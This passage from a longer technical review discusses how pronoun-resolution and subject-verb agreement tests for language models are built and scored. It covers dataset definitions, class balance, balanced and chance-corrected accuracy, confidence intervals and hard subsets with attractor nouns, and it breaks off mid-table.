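Porada and Cheung first suspected that Llama was neglecting gender and number, which a system never has to check to solve Winograd items. They added this information to the prompt in sentences such as 'The grammatical gender of "Jim" is male' and ran the model on ARRAU's validation items, which are separate from the test items in the table. Accuracy was 0.86 without any addition, 0.87 with gender stated and 0.85 with number stated. Stating whether each candidate was a person, an organisation or a place left it at 0.86, and stating the distance between the expressions lowered it to 0.84. When the prompt revealed the right answer, accuracy rose to 0.99.

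Missing information about the candidates is therefore an unlikely cause, at least on ARRAU. But the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. With only 179 items, one point is about two items, and Llama trailed less on ARRAU than on any other attested dataset in the table. The result also leaves open whether the model uses the information it has. A model can have the information that Jim is male and still give too little weight to the fact that the pronoun is *she*. The 0.99 doesn't settle this, since copying a stated answer doesn't require matching features.

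Their other explanation depends on the difference between coreference and substitutability. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing. A candidate is substitutable if it fits well in the pronoun's place. In the sentence about Jim and Kevin, a system can delete *he* and compare how well each name fits before "was so upset". Deleting *he* removes no clue, because it could refer to either man. But deleting *she* from an invented sentence, "Anna told Tom that she had won", removes the only clue to who won, and both names fit the gap.

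Winogrande items have this form from the start. As *WinoWhat* (2025) explains, they contain a blank where a Winograd item has a pronoun, and Porada and Cheung had to add pronouns. Filling a blank with a likely word is close to what a language model does in training, so models may do unusually well on puzzles that reward substitution. Porada and Cheung suggest this hypothesis but did not test it. One test would be to divide the attested items into those where both candidates match the pronoun in gender and number and those where only one does. If the hypothesis is right, Llama should trail mainly on items where only one candidate matches.

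There is better evidence for a third difference, how often a text mentions a person or thing. Porada and Cheung combined the two systems by using Maverick's answer when Maverick linked the pronoun to more than one other expression in the text, and Llama's answer otherwise. The combination scored 0.90 on OntoGUM, 0.95 on PreCo and 0.84 on the original Winograd set, matching or beating the better system each time. Porada concludes that the supervised system is stronger on people and things mentioned repeatedly, and the language model on those mentioned rarely.

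A one-sentence puzzle seldom mentions anyone more than once before the pronoun, so the rule sends most puzzles to the system that is better at them. This may explain part of the gain, but it can't explain the result on GAP, where all the sentences come from Wikipedia and the combination still scored 0.91, against 0.88 for Maverick and 0.77 for Llama.

Porada and Cheung acknowledge that they tested only English, left out reflexives and first- and second-person pronouns, and did not break the errors down by genre or study the differences in annotation closely. They expect larger models to do better and accept that another prompt might help. They think leaked test items are unlikely to explain the pattern, because it appears on datasets that probably did not leak.

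### What two candidates and three sentences leave out

The conversion changes how hard the attested pronouns are. One ARRAU item contains the advice "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly", with *you* and *make-up* as the candidates for *it*. No competent English speaker would consider *you*. A GAP item is much harder. It mentions "King Edward VII, Czar Nicholas II of Russia and his wife Alexandra", and the candidates for *his* are the two monarchs.

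The random draw can produce either kind of item from the same passage. Suppose a passage mentions a girl, her mother and a car, and *she* refers to the girl. If the program draws the mother as the wrong candidate, the item is a real test of reference. If it draws the car, a system only needs to know that people don't normally call a car *she*. Always choosing a wrong candidate of the same gender and number would probably lower the scores on every attested dataset without changing the text. Some of the difference between attested and constructed scores may therefore reflect the choice of wrong candidates.

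The three-sentence window removes pronouns whose antecedents lie further back. Porada and Cheung defend it by citing an older study of another collection, in which 95% of antecedents were close to the pronoun. The conversion also drops any passage with more than one earlier expression for the pronoun's referent. For example, "Anna came home late. She was tired, so she went to bed" gives no test item for the second *she*. Such passages are common in ordinary prose. Pronouns that refer to two people mentioned separately are also excluded.

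Supplying the candidates helps considerably. When Porada and Cheung used a prompt that left Llama to produce the antecedent itself, and checked whether the words matched, accuracy was near chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU. They suspect that the difficulty lay in producing the right stretch of text. A model can identify who *he* refers to and still give the wrong number of words. In a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, one set of annotators marked only "man" as the antecedent, whereas the OntoNotes rules would require "a young man of large fortune from the north of England".

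The full task is harder still, since a system must find all the expressions in a document that refer to something and group those that refer to the same thing. An annual contest measures this by averaging three scores, each of which penalises both the links or groupings a system misses and those it wrongly adds. Its organisers, Novák, Konopík and colleagues, reported in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) that the best specialised system scored 75.84 and the best one based on a large language model scored 62.96. They warned against dismissing language models, because the winner's developer had tuned it to the contest's data for years, while the other teams had had a few months.

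A year later the gap had nearly closed. In *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, Straka (2026) reports scores of 77.11 for the best specialised system, Straka's own, and 74.32 for the best language model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on the contest's data. On two of the English datasets, GUM and LitBank, the two systems were within half a point of each other. The team that entered the Gemma model had trained it first on all the datasets together and then on each one separately, so that it could learn each dataset's annotation rules. The gain may therefore come partly from learning those rules and not only from resolving pronouns better.

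Prompting without further training did much worse in the same contest. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 46.19 with a few worked examples per dataset, below the baseline's 54.54. But the team did not try to restore omitted pronouns, which count towards the score in languages such as Czech and Spanish, where speakers often leave the subject out. Because the result comes from one small model and a method that skipped these pronouns, it is poor evidence of what the strongest current models can do when prompted.

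### When two datasets measure different things

Social scientists use the term convergent validity for agreement between instruments that are meant to measure the same thing. If two such instruments disagree, at least one of them is affected by something else. Porada applies the idea to coreference tests, which lack convergent validity when datasets with the same declared purpose rank the same systems differently.

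One cause is that researchers don't agree on what coreference is. Porada, Olteanu and colleagues first made this argument in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023), and Porada develops it by comparing OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, whose training texts were annotated by players of an online game. In "he is the teacher", PreCo's annotators linked *he* to *the teacher*, but the other two datasets' rules don't count this as coreference. PreCo's annotators also linked two uses of *trees* in a passage about trees in general, which the OntoNotes rules normally exclude. Of the three, only OntoNotes allows a link between a noun phrase and an earlier verb, such as *grow*.

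Porada trained the same system, LingMess, on each of the three datasets and tested every version on all of them. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the annotators' links that a system finds with the share of its own links that are right. On PreCo's test texts, the version trained on PreCo scored 70.5 for general nouns like *trees*, and the version trained on OntoNotes scored 12.0. For links like the one between *he* and *the teacher* in *he is the teacher*, the scores were 63.7 and 0.8. On the OntoNotes test texts, the PreCo version found 1,158 structures of this type, but the annotators had marked only 12 such expressions. Many of the results counted as errors would have been correct under PreCo's rules.

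Differences like these can also change which system scores higher. LingMess and a much larger system, LinkAppend, were both trained on OntoNotes, and LinkAppend scored higher on four of five other datasets. The exception was LitBank, a collection of English literature, where LingMess scored 65.5 and LinkAppend 64.3. LitBank's annotators marked only pronouns and six categories of noun, such as people and places. LingMess tends to mark fewer expressions than LinkAppend, and Porada suggests that this tendency, which lowers its scores elsewhere, may have helped it on LitBank.

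Test sets that share a definition can still rank systems differently. OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes rules, but when Porada rebuilt four systems on the same underlying language model, the newest scored higher than the oldest on OntoNotes (81.7 to 81.2) and lower on OntoGUM (66.4 to 66.9). A third system was best on GAP. The differences between the newest and oldest systems are small, but both dropped about 15 points from OntoNotes to OntoGUM. New genres probably account for some of that drop, and uneven annotation for a little more. For example, in phrases like "the bed itself", systems linked *itself* to the bed and lost credit because the OntoGUM annotation has no such link.

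Most of these disputes concern nouns, so a test limited to pronouns with noun antecedents avoids many of them. But the definition still affects which items get into such a test. In the invented passage "Abe is the teacher. He lives nearby," *he* refers to Abe under both the OntoNotes and PreCo rules. Under the OntoNotes rules, its only antecedent is *Abe*, so the passage can be included. Under PreCo's rules, *the teacher* is also an antecedent, so the conversion used by Porada and Cheung would discard the passage.

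Differences in definition can't fully explain the reversal between puzzles and attested text, since nobody disputes what counts as an antecedent in the sentence about Jim and Kevin. Porada and Cheung conclude that the two kinds of dataset draw on different but overlapping abilities. Their results support this, although home advantage and the random choice of wrong candidates probably enlarge the difference. If they are right, a single figure for "pronoun resolution" averages over abilities that a system may have to very different degrees.

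### Choosing sentences for a claim

To support a claim about how well a system handles pronouns in news reports, the tester should sample whole news reports, keep the pronouns whose antecedents are far away, and let the system find the antecedent without a list of candidates. It makes sense to accept any answer that clearly identifies the right person, unless the claim is about following a particular set of annotation rules. If the tester has to use two candidates because of cost, they should report how many pronouns they discarded and how they chose the wrong candidates.

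Attested sentences are poor evidence that a model follows the antecedent rather than, say, the most recent pronoun, because showing this requires versions of a text that differ in only one respect. Testers have to construct those versions or edit existing sentences. Templates are suitable if there are many frames and the tester reports accuracy for each frame as well as overall. Edited attested sentences are a useful second source. A tester could take a Wikipedia passage, swap the two people's names and pronouns, and see whether the model's answer changes with them. Someone has to read the edited passages, because a swap can make a text contradict itself.

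To show that one model is better than another at resolving pronouns in general, a tester needs to compare them on both kinds of sentence and get the same ranking on each. If the rankings differ, the tester can only make a narrower claim, such as "better on Winograd items" or "better on Wikipedia". Porada also recommends reporting results separately for each type of case and, when comparing two system designs, building both on the same language model.

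The most useful way to divide pronoun items is by whether the wrong candidate matches the pronoun in gender and number. Accuracy on matching items shows how well a system handles real ambiguity, while accuracy on the others shows whether it uses the pronoun's form at all. Winograd sets contain only matching items, while sets of attested sentences contain both kinds, in proportions that depend on the text and on how the candidates are drawn.

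## Class balance, chance levels and sample size

Suppose a pronoun test has 100 items, and the right answer is *he* in 70 of them, *she* in 25 and *they* in 5. A program that always answers *he* scores 70%. Each of the three answers is a class, and their shares of the items are the test's class balance. A model's score of 84% on this test would be much less impressive than the same score on a test with equal classes.

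### Measures from one table of counts

This invented table shows how a model might reach 84%. Each row covers the items with one right answer.

| Right answer | Model answers *he* | Model answers *she* | Model answers *they* | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *he* | 68 | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| *she* | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| *they* | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 82 | 17 | 1 | 100 |

Let N be the number of items, K the number of classes, n_c the number of items in class c, and k_c the number of those that the model gets right. Then

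accuracy = (sum of k_c over all classes) / N

majority-class baseline = (largest n_c) / N

per-class accuracy r_c = k_c / n_c

balanced accuracy = (sum of r_c over all classes) / K

The majority-class baseline is 70%. The model's per-class accuracy is 97.1% for *he*, 60% for *she* and 20% for *they*. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of these three figures, is 59.0%. The program that always prints *he* gets 100%, 0% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 33.3%.

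*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) uses a bet to explain balanced accuracy, which it calls macro recall. A player pays one coin per item, and a right answer pays out at fair odds, the number of items divided by the size of the class. In the example, a right *they* returns 20 coins, a right *she* 4 and a right *he* about 1.43. Always betting on *he* breaks even. Betting 100 coins on the answers of the model in the table returns 177.

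Balanced accuracy has the advantage of staying the same when class sizes change, as long as the model's accuracy within each class stays the same. Opitz shows that this isn't true of the F1 averages that many papers report, because F1 also depends on how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer. In the table, 15 of the 17 *she* answers are right. With half as many *he* items, about 15 of 16 would be right for the same model.

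Balanced accuracy is noisier than accuracy when a class is small. One more right answer among the five *they* items would raise accuracy by 1 point and balanced accuracy by 6.7. Poor results on a small class can also lower balanced accuracy substantially. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) includes a table of 1,550 items in which accuracy is 68.9% and balanced accuracy is 61.5%, largely because the classifier gets only 5 of the 62 items in the smallest class right.

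Chance-corrected accuracy rescales the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result depends on what counts as chance. Picking blindly among K options gives a chance level of 1/K, which *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) describes as a naive expectation. With that correction, the model gets 0.76, but the program that always prints *he* gets 0.55. Using the majority-class baseline instead gives the model 0.47 and the program 0. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures defined in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022), takes chance to be the accuracy of random answers in the same proportions as the model's own. For the model, that is 0.70 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.62, so its kappa is 0.58. The program's kappa is again 0. Correcting with 1/K is safe only when the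 classes are the same size.

Correcting for chance helps compare accuracy on tests with different numbers of options. RUFF has four sets of pronouns, so random guessing scores 25% on average, compared with 33.3% on a test limited to *he*, *she* and *they*. After this correction, 70% accuracy with three options is equivalent to about 66% with four.

### A Winograd test where one answer scores 65%

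One widely used test has a majority-class baseline far above 50%. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) collects eight language tasks, one of which turns Winograd sentences into true/false questions. Each item marks a pronoun and a noun, and the question is whether the pronoun refers to the noun. In one item, Mark has told Pete many lies, Pete has put them in a book, and the text ends "He should have been more truthful." The marked words are *Pete* and *He*, and the right answer is "false" because *He* refers to Mark.

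Always giving the more common answer scores 65.1% on the test items (95 of 146). BERT, which had trained on 554 examples of the task, scored 64.3%, about one item fewer. Human annotators scored 100%. BERT's training therefore produced no measurable gain over the majority answer, although its score is above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Wang and colleagues suspect that there was too little training data. They also report that on an earlier version of the task, many teams submitted the majority answer for every item.

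The baseline depends on the task format, even when the sentences are the same. Porada and Cheung gave systems Winograd items with two candidate antecedents, so guessing scored 50%. Maverick's 73% on their version of the SuperGLUE set is 23 points above that baseline. On the true/false version, where always choosing the majority answer scores 65%, 73% would be only 8 points above the baseline.

*SuperGLUE* also includes a measure of gender bias on which a model can score perfectly by always giving the same answer. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs, differing only in the gender of a pronoun, for which the model gives both sentences the same answer. BERT scored 97.8%, but its accuracy was only 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues warn that the bias score is meaningless unless accuracy is also high.

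### Two models that change places

Class balance can also determine which of two models scores higher. Trinley and colleagues measured the accuracy of ten open-weight models on RUFF texts with the pronouns *he*, *she* and *they* before studying the models' internals. The simplest texts mention only one person. The prompt listed the three pronouns in random order, and the researchers scored the answers by forced choice.

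The paper gives percentages. The counts below are the whole numbers that reproduce them, assuming 500 items split as evenly as possible.

| Right answer | Items | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *he* | 167 | 164 (98.2%) | 148 (88.6%) |
| *she* | 167 | 133 (79.6%) | 102 (61.1%) |
| *they* | 166 | 51 (30.7%) | 166 (100.0%) |
| All | 500 | 348 (69.6%) | 416 (83.2%) |

Llama leads by 13.6 points, but OLMo is better on two of the three pronouns. For a text in which the pronouns have shares w_he, w_she and w_they, the expected accuracy is

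accuracy = w_he × r_he + w_she × r_she + w_they × r_they

With the illustrative mix of 70% *he*, 25% *she* and 5% *they*, OLMo scores 0.70 × 98.2 + 0.25 × 79.6 + 0.05 × 30.7 = 90.2%, and Llama scores 82.3%. This reverses their ranking, even though the models' answers are unchanged.

Which model leads depends mostly on the share of *they*. OLMo leads if that share is below about 12%, whatever the balance between *he* and *she*, and Llama leads if it is above about 21%. In between, the result depends on how common *she* is, because OLMo's advantage is larger on *she* than on *he*.

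OLMo scores 90.2% with the 70/25/5 mix even though it gets more than two thirds of the *they* items wrong. Equal weights can have the opposite effect, making a model look less accurate than it would be on text with that mix. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.4% on *he*, 53.3% on *she* and 13.3% on *they*, for an overall 52.4%. With the 70/25/5 mix, it would score 77.3%, because the pronouns it handles worst are also the rarest. Always answering *he* would score 70% on the same text, so the higher figure isn't evidence of much tracking.

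### Which mix supports which claim

The share of each pronoun depends on the text, so no single mix is correct. In one set of ambiguous pronouns from Wikipedia, masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by nine to one. Gautam and colleagues report that over 75% of respondents to the Gender Census, an online survey of people who don't fit the categories of woman and man, chose *they*, so it might well be the majority pronoun in text about those respondents. If 75% of a text's pronouns were *they* and the rest were split evenly between *he* and *she*, OLMo would score 45% and Llama 94%.

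An equal mix of pronouns suits a claim about ability, for example that a model reuses whichever pronoun the text has given. A model that can do this should manage it for *they* as well as for *he*, even though *they* is rare in ordinary text. Equal weights also suit a claim about fairness, because OLMo's accuracy for a person who goes by *they* is 30.7%, however many other people go by *he*.

A natural mix of pronouns suits a claim about how often a system will be right in a particular kind of text, and the tester has to count the pronouns in a sample of that text to find the mix. Reweighting a template test to match it doesn't reliably predict accuracy on the text, because the formula keeps the accuracy for each class fixed. The *he* sentences in a newspaper may be harder or easier than those in RUFF. OLMo's 90.2% is for RUFF sentences in a different proportion, and its accuracy on a newspaper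 could be quite different.

The per-class figures serve both purposes, since a reader can combine them in any proportion. They also show failures that an average can hide. Gautam and colleagues found that some small Pythia models got almost none of the *xe* items right, even with only one person in the text. Because *xe* is the answer to a quarter of the items, these models could have scored at most about 75% overall, even with every other pronoun right. BERT-large, by contrast, scored 78% on *xe* but only 60% on *they*.

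The mix of grammatical forms also affects accuracy. On the same 500 items, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 66.7% when the blank needed a subject form such as *he*, 95.9% for object forms such as *him* and 88.7% for possessives. The model would therefore score lower on a text with many subject pronouns, even if the three sets of pronouns were equally common.

### Balancing a collection of real text

GAP, a collection of ambiguous pronouns from Wikipedia, shows how testers can balance sentences taken from real texts. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced the collection to correct an imbalance in earlier datasets. Feminine pronouns made up less than 25% of the gendered pronouns in the OntoNotes test texts, 12% in the Wikipedia articles in WikiCoref, and 28% and 33% in two Winograd collections.

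Webster and colleagues used a program to search Wikipedia for passages with two names and a pronoun that could refer to either person. The search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so they sampled the feminine ones more heavily until the numbers were equal. Human annotators then marked whom each pronoun referred to. They often marked both names for feminine pronouns, because the passage gave a woman's stage name and married name, or a character and the actor. Webster and colleagues discarded these passages and then removed masculine examples to restore the balance, which left 4,454 passages.

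Each question in GAP contains a pronoun and the answer is a name, so balancing the pronouns doesn't balance the answers. Webster and colleagues balanced the answers separately. The first name is right in 1,979 passages, the second in 1,985 and neither in 490, so always choosing the first name gets 44% of the passages right.

"Mind the GAP" reports four numbers for each system: F1 for masculine pronouns, F1 for feminine pronouns, the feminine score divided by the masculine one, and F1 for all pronouns together. On the development set, a neural system from 2016 scored 68.4 on masculine pronouns and 59.9 on feminine ones, while a neural system from 2017 scored 67.2 and 62.2. The 2017 system was slightly ahead overall, by 64.7 to 64.2. If the dataset had kept Wikipedia's ratio of nine masculine pronouns to one feminine, the 2016 system would have led by roughly a point.

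A test set with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns can still be harder for one gender. A baseline that picked a person's name at random from the passage scored 43.6 on masculine pronouns and 39.3 on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.90, although it used no information about gender. This is probably because the passages with feminine pronouns contain more names of other people. When the baseline could choose only between the two marked names, it scored 47.5 on masculine pronouns and 50.5 on feminine ones. The 2017 system's ratio of 0.92 is close to the 0.90 from random choice among all the names, so bias in the system may not explain the whole gap.

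### How much a score could vary by luck

A score also depends on which items happened to end up in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar items, and the aim is to estimate the model's accuracy on that larger set. If p is the observed accuracy, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

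A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true accuracy in 95 of 100 repetitions. This formula often does worse on small tests. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. The formula also fails at a perfect score, where the interval has zero width. Llama's 166 right answers out of 166 for *they* would imply that the model never makes a mistake on that pronoun.

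Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has

centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96. For Llama's perfect score on *they*, it runs from 97.7% to 100%.

The next table gives Wilson intervals for three test sizes. PDP, a set of pronoun problems from published texts, has 80 items. The original Winograd set has 273, and each random sample that Gautam and colleagues drew from RUFF has 2,160.

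| Observed accuracy | 80 items | 273 items | 2,160 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.3–60.7% | 44.1–55.9% | 47.9–52.1% |
| 80% | 70.0–87.3% | 74.9–84.3% | 78.3–81.6% |
| 95% | 87.8–98.0% | 91.7–97.0% | 94.0–95.8% |
| 100% | 95.4–100% | 98.6–100% | 99.8–100% |

With 80 items, a model that scores 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 87%. For this reason, Porada and Cheung say it is hard to draw general conclusions from PDP. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many items. In RUFF, results for a single pronoun have wider intervals than the total because each of the four pronoun sets has only 540 of the 2,160 items.

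The same reasoning applies to the true/false Winograd task. A model would need about 107 right answers out of 146, or 73%, for its whole confidence interval to lie above 65.1%, the accuracy of always giving the majority answer.

When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends working with the difference on each item. Both models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the luck cancels out. If only model A is right on b items and only model B is right on c items, the 95% margin for the difference in accuracy is approximately

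1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose that model A gets 30 of the 273 Winograd items right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 19 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 4.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.0, so B may still be the better model. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would widen the margin to about 6.7 points.

Published tables rarely include b and c, but the wider margin is a useful check. On the original Winograd set, Llama 3.1 70B led Maverick by 11 points over 180 usable items, with a margin of 8.7. Maverick led by 6 points on PreCo, with a margin of 1.7. It also led by 6 points on OntoGUM, but with only 236 items the margin was 6.0, about the same size as the lead, so the difference could be due to chance. The reversal that Porada and Cheung reported between puzzles and ordinary text is therefore better supported on PreCo than on OntoGUM.

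In the reversal between OLMo and Llama-3.1-8B, both leads also exceed their margins of error. Llama leads by 13.6 points with equal classes, with a margin of about 4.3, and OLMo leads by 7.9 points under the 70/25/5 mix, with a margin of about 4.4.

### Items made from the same template

All these margins assume that the items are independent, meaning that once a model's overall accuracy is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Items built from one template usually violate this, since a model that handles one sentence badly can get many items wrong. Each RUFF sample of 2,160 texts uses 180 final sentences, one for each combination of 60 occupations and three grammatical cases, so each final sentence appears 12 times.

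Miller deals with this through clustered standard errors. For each template t, the tester calculates D_t, the number of right answers minus the number expected at the model's overall accuracy. The standard error is then approximately

√(sum of D_t² over all templates) / N

and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin. If the items are independent, the D_t values stay small and the result is close to the ordinary one. If all 12 items in a template are always right or wrong together, the test is only as informative as one with 180 items.

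For equal-sized templates, a simpler formula shows how quickly the information shrinks:

effective number of items = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between scores on items from the same template. At 80% accuracy, the margin on 2,160 items is 1.7 points if ρ is 0. With a modest ρ of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to 675 independent items and the margin is 3.0 points. With a ρ of 1, the margin is 5.8 points.

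The correlation for a given model must be estimated from its answers, and it can be negative. For example, each RUFF final sentence appears equally often with each of the four pronouns, so a model that always answers *he* gets exactly 3 of the 12 items right for every template. Every D_t is therefore zero, and so is the clustered margin. A zero margin is sensible here because a new template balanced in the same way would again give exactly 25%.

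On other tests, clustering the standard errors can make them much larger. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage, the increase was only 10%. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are unreliable when the test is small, and they recommend using a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

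RUFF's items are also dependent because their opening sentences come from only 30 context templates. Items about an accountant and a plumber can share the same opening about a big meal, and grouping items by final sentence doesn't account for this. Gautam and colleagues averaged accuracy over three random samples and reported the standard deviation between them. All three samples draw on the same templates, so the standard deviation mostly reflects which combinations were sampled. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with 180 new final sentences.

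Repeated answers to the same item are not independent. Gautam's study of distilled models, for example, has five replies from each model to every item, one for each wording of the prompt. A tester should either average the replies to each item before calculating an interval or group them by item in the calculation. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations for repeated answers and for comparisons between models, using decades-old statistical methods.

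Pronouns in attested text are also clustered, because one person can account for many of them. When Webster and colleagues scored systems on OntoNotes, the 1,095 feminine pairs of a pronoun and a name came from only 104 groups of expressions, each group referring to one person, and the 2,091 masculine pairs came from 403. The feminine score was therefore much less certain than the number of pairs suggests, and a few women mentioned many times could move it noticeably. For GAP, they allowed at most one example per Wikipedia article for each pronoun form, such as *his*. A similar limit would drastically shrink a template test, so the best way to make its score more certain is to write more templates.

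## Simple baselines and hard subsets in agreement tests

A large test with balanced classes can still be easy, and even balanced accuracy gives easy and hard items in the same class equal weight. Agreement tests illustrate this well because researchers have run very simple baselines on them and sorted the items by difficulty.

### What a network can do with nouns alone

The 2016 study by Linzen and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They made about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs. In each item, a model reads the words before the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The original sentence supplies the answer, so nobody has to identify the subject. They used 90% of the items for testing to get enough examples of rare constructions, with 9% for training and 1% for validation.

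Their model was a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state after each. They trained it directly on the choice between singular and plural, and it was wrong on 0.83% of the test items, compared with 32% for always answering "singular".

A second baseline makes the 0.83% error rate look less impressive. Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of network on only the common nouns, in their original order. For "The keys to the cabinet", it received *keys* and *cabinet*, without the *to* that shows how they are related. Its error rate was 4.2%, or 4.5% when it also received names and pronouns. The nouns and their order are therefore enough to get about 95% of the items right. Many sentences are short, and the verb often comes right after its subject.

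The two networks differ much more when the last noun before the verb is an attractor. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is for a rule that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. The first entry in that column is an estimate, explained below.

| Items | Network with all the words | Network with nouns only | Most recent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 4.2 | about 4 |
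| Last noun is an attractor | 6.5 (singular subject), 5.4 (plural subject) | 46.4 | 100 |
| Four attractors | 17.6 | up to 84 | 100 |

An error rate of 84% is far worse than guessing, so the attractors must have been misleading the noun-only network. The full network used the other words to avoid most of these errors, but it depended heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when a word like *that* introduced one ("The landmarks that this article lists here are") and 25% when the sentence left that word out. Distance alone barely raised the error rate, even when 15 words separated the subject from the verb, as long as none of those words was a noun.

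### How the total hides the hard items

If h is the share of hard items, then

total error = h × (error on hard items) + (1 − h) × (error on easy items)

The full network's error rate was about 0.6% when no noun came between subject and verb, and about 6% after an attractor. A total of 0.83% fits these figures if roughly 4% of the items are hard:

0.04 × 6% + 0.96 × 0.6% ≈ 0.8%

Another model that did equally well on the easy items but got every hard one wrong would have a total error of 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 0.6%, or about 4.6%. It would be 95.4% accurate without ever finding the subject when an attractor came last. The estimate of 4% comes from the rule in the table's last column, which behaves in much the same way.

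Items with four attractors are so rare that they barely affect the overall error rate. Even if there were a thousand of them among the 1.21 million test items, getting them all wrong would add less than 0.1 percentage points. To measure performance on them, a tester has to report them separately or include more of them. Training on more of the hard items also helped a little. When Linzen and colleagues trained a network only on items with at least one noun between subject and verb, its error rate on items with exactly one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%.

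### Models trained only to predict words

Language models don't normally receive labels marking which verbs are singular. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained another LSTM of the same size on next-word prediction alone, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It got 6.78% of all items wrong and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. The noun-only networks, which had been trained on the labels, made fewer errors overall.

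Google's best language model of the time had 1.04 billion parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the small LSTM, but it still got 28.5% wrong on a sample of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small model. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than always answering "singular". Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn this kind of agreement and that models needed more direct training.

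Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*. They ran the same test and found that LSTM language models do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity, and that building sentence structure into the model improved the results further. A lack of capacity can't fully explain the earlier errors, since Google's model had plenty. That model had also learned from different text, which may have contributed to its errors.

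BERT did better still. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) took Linzen and colleagues' sentences with attractors, hid the verb in each, and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. BERT chose the correct form in 96% to 97% of cases, whether the sentence had one attractor or four.

Goldberg removed the items with *is* and *are* because BERT, unlike the LSTMs, could use the words after the verb. In "The dogs are animals", for example, the plural *animals* shows that the verb should be plural. BERT had also trained on Wikipedia, where the test sentences came from, so it might have memorized some of them.

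### Sentences that make no sense

A model can also use meaning to choose the right verb form. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", an example from Linzen and colleagues, only the people, not the capital, can eat, so a model could choose *eat* over *eats* without working out the grammar. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) controlled for this in *Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically* by replacing each content word in real sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. Applied to the cabinet example, the method might produce "The rivers to the sandwich are on the opinion" (an invented case). The verb should still be plural, but the meanings of the words no longer help a model choose it.

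Marvin and Linzen report that Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM was right on 81% of the original English sentences and 74% of the nonsense ones. The model lost some accuracy without the help of meaning but stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. On the nonsense sentences, Goldberg got 83% with the smaller version of BERT and 80% with the larger. Since BERT can't have memorised these sentences, much of its ability must be more general.

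The nonsense control does not rule out the most-recent-noun rule, which works equally well on nonsense. Only sentences with attractors can rule it out, and the English set has few. Of the 383 pairs Goldberg used, 311 had no attractor, 63 had one and nine had two. The smaller BERT scored 84% with no attractor and 81% with one. This small drop suggests BERT wasn't simply following the last noun, but 63 pairs are too few to measure the difference well.

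### Templates that cover every combination

Attractors are rare in ordinary text, so Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences. Each template with two nouns appears in all four combinations of singular and plural, so the nouns differ in number in half the pairs. A rule that always matches the verb to the most recent noun therefore gets exactly 50% on a template like "The farmer near the parents smiles".

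Marvin and Linzen tested an LSTM language model trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. It scored 94% on simple agreement ("The author laughs") but only 83% on simple reflexives ("The senators embarrassed themselves"), while people scored 96% on both. The problem was mostly the word *herself*. A second version of the LSTM, which had extra training in grammar, scored 86% on simple reflexives, with 100% accuracy for *himself* and *themselves* but 49% for *herself*. Marvin and Linzen suggest that *herself* was too rare for the model to learn its grammatical number well, or that the model was less likely to link it to occupations such as surgeon.

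The LSTM scored 55% on reflexives across a relative clause, where people scored 87%. It is tempting to read 55% as guesswork, but the breakdown in Marvin and Linzen's appendix shows a clear pattern:

| Example | Subject | Nearer noun | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
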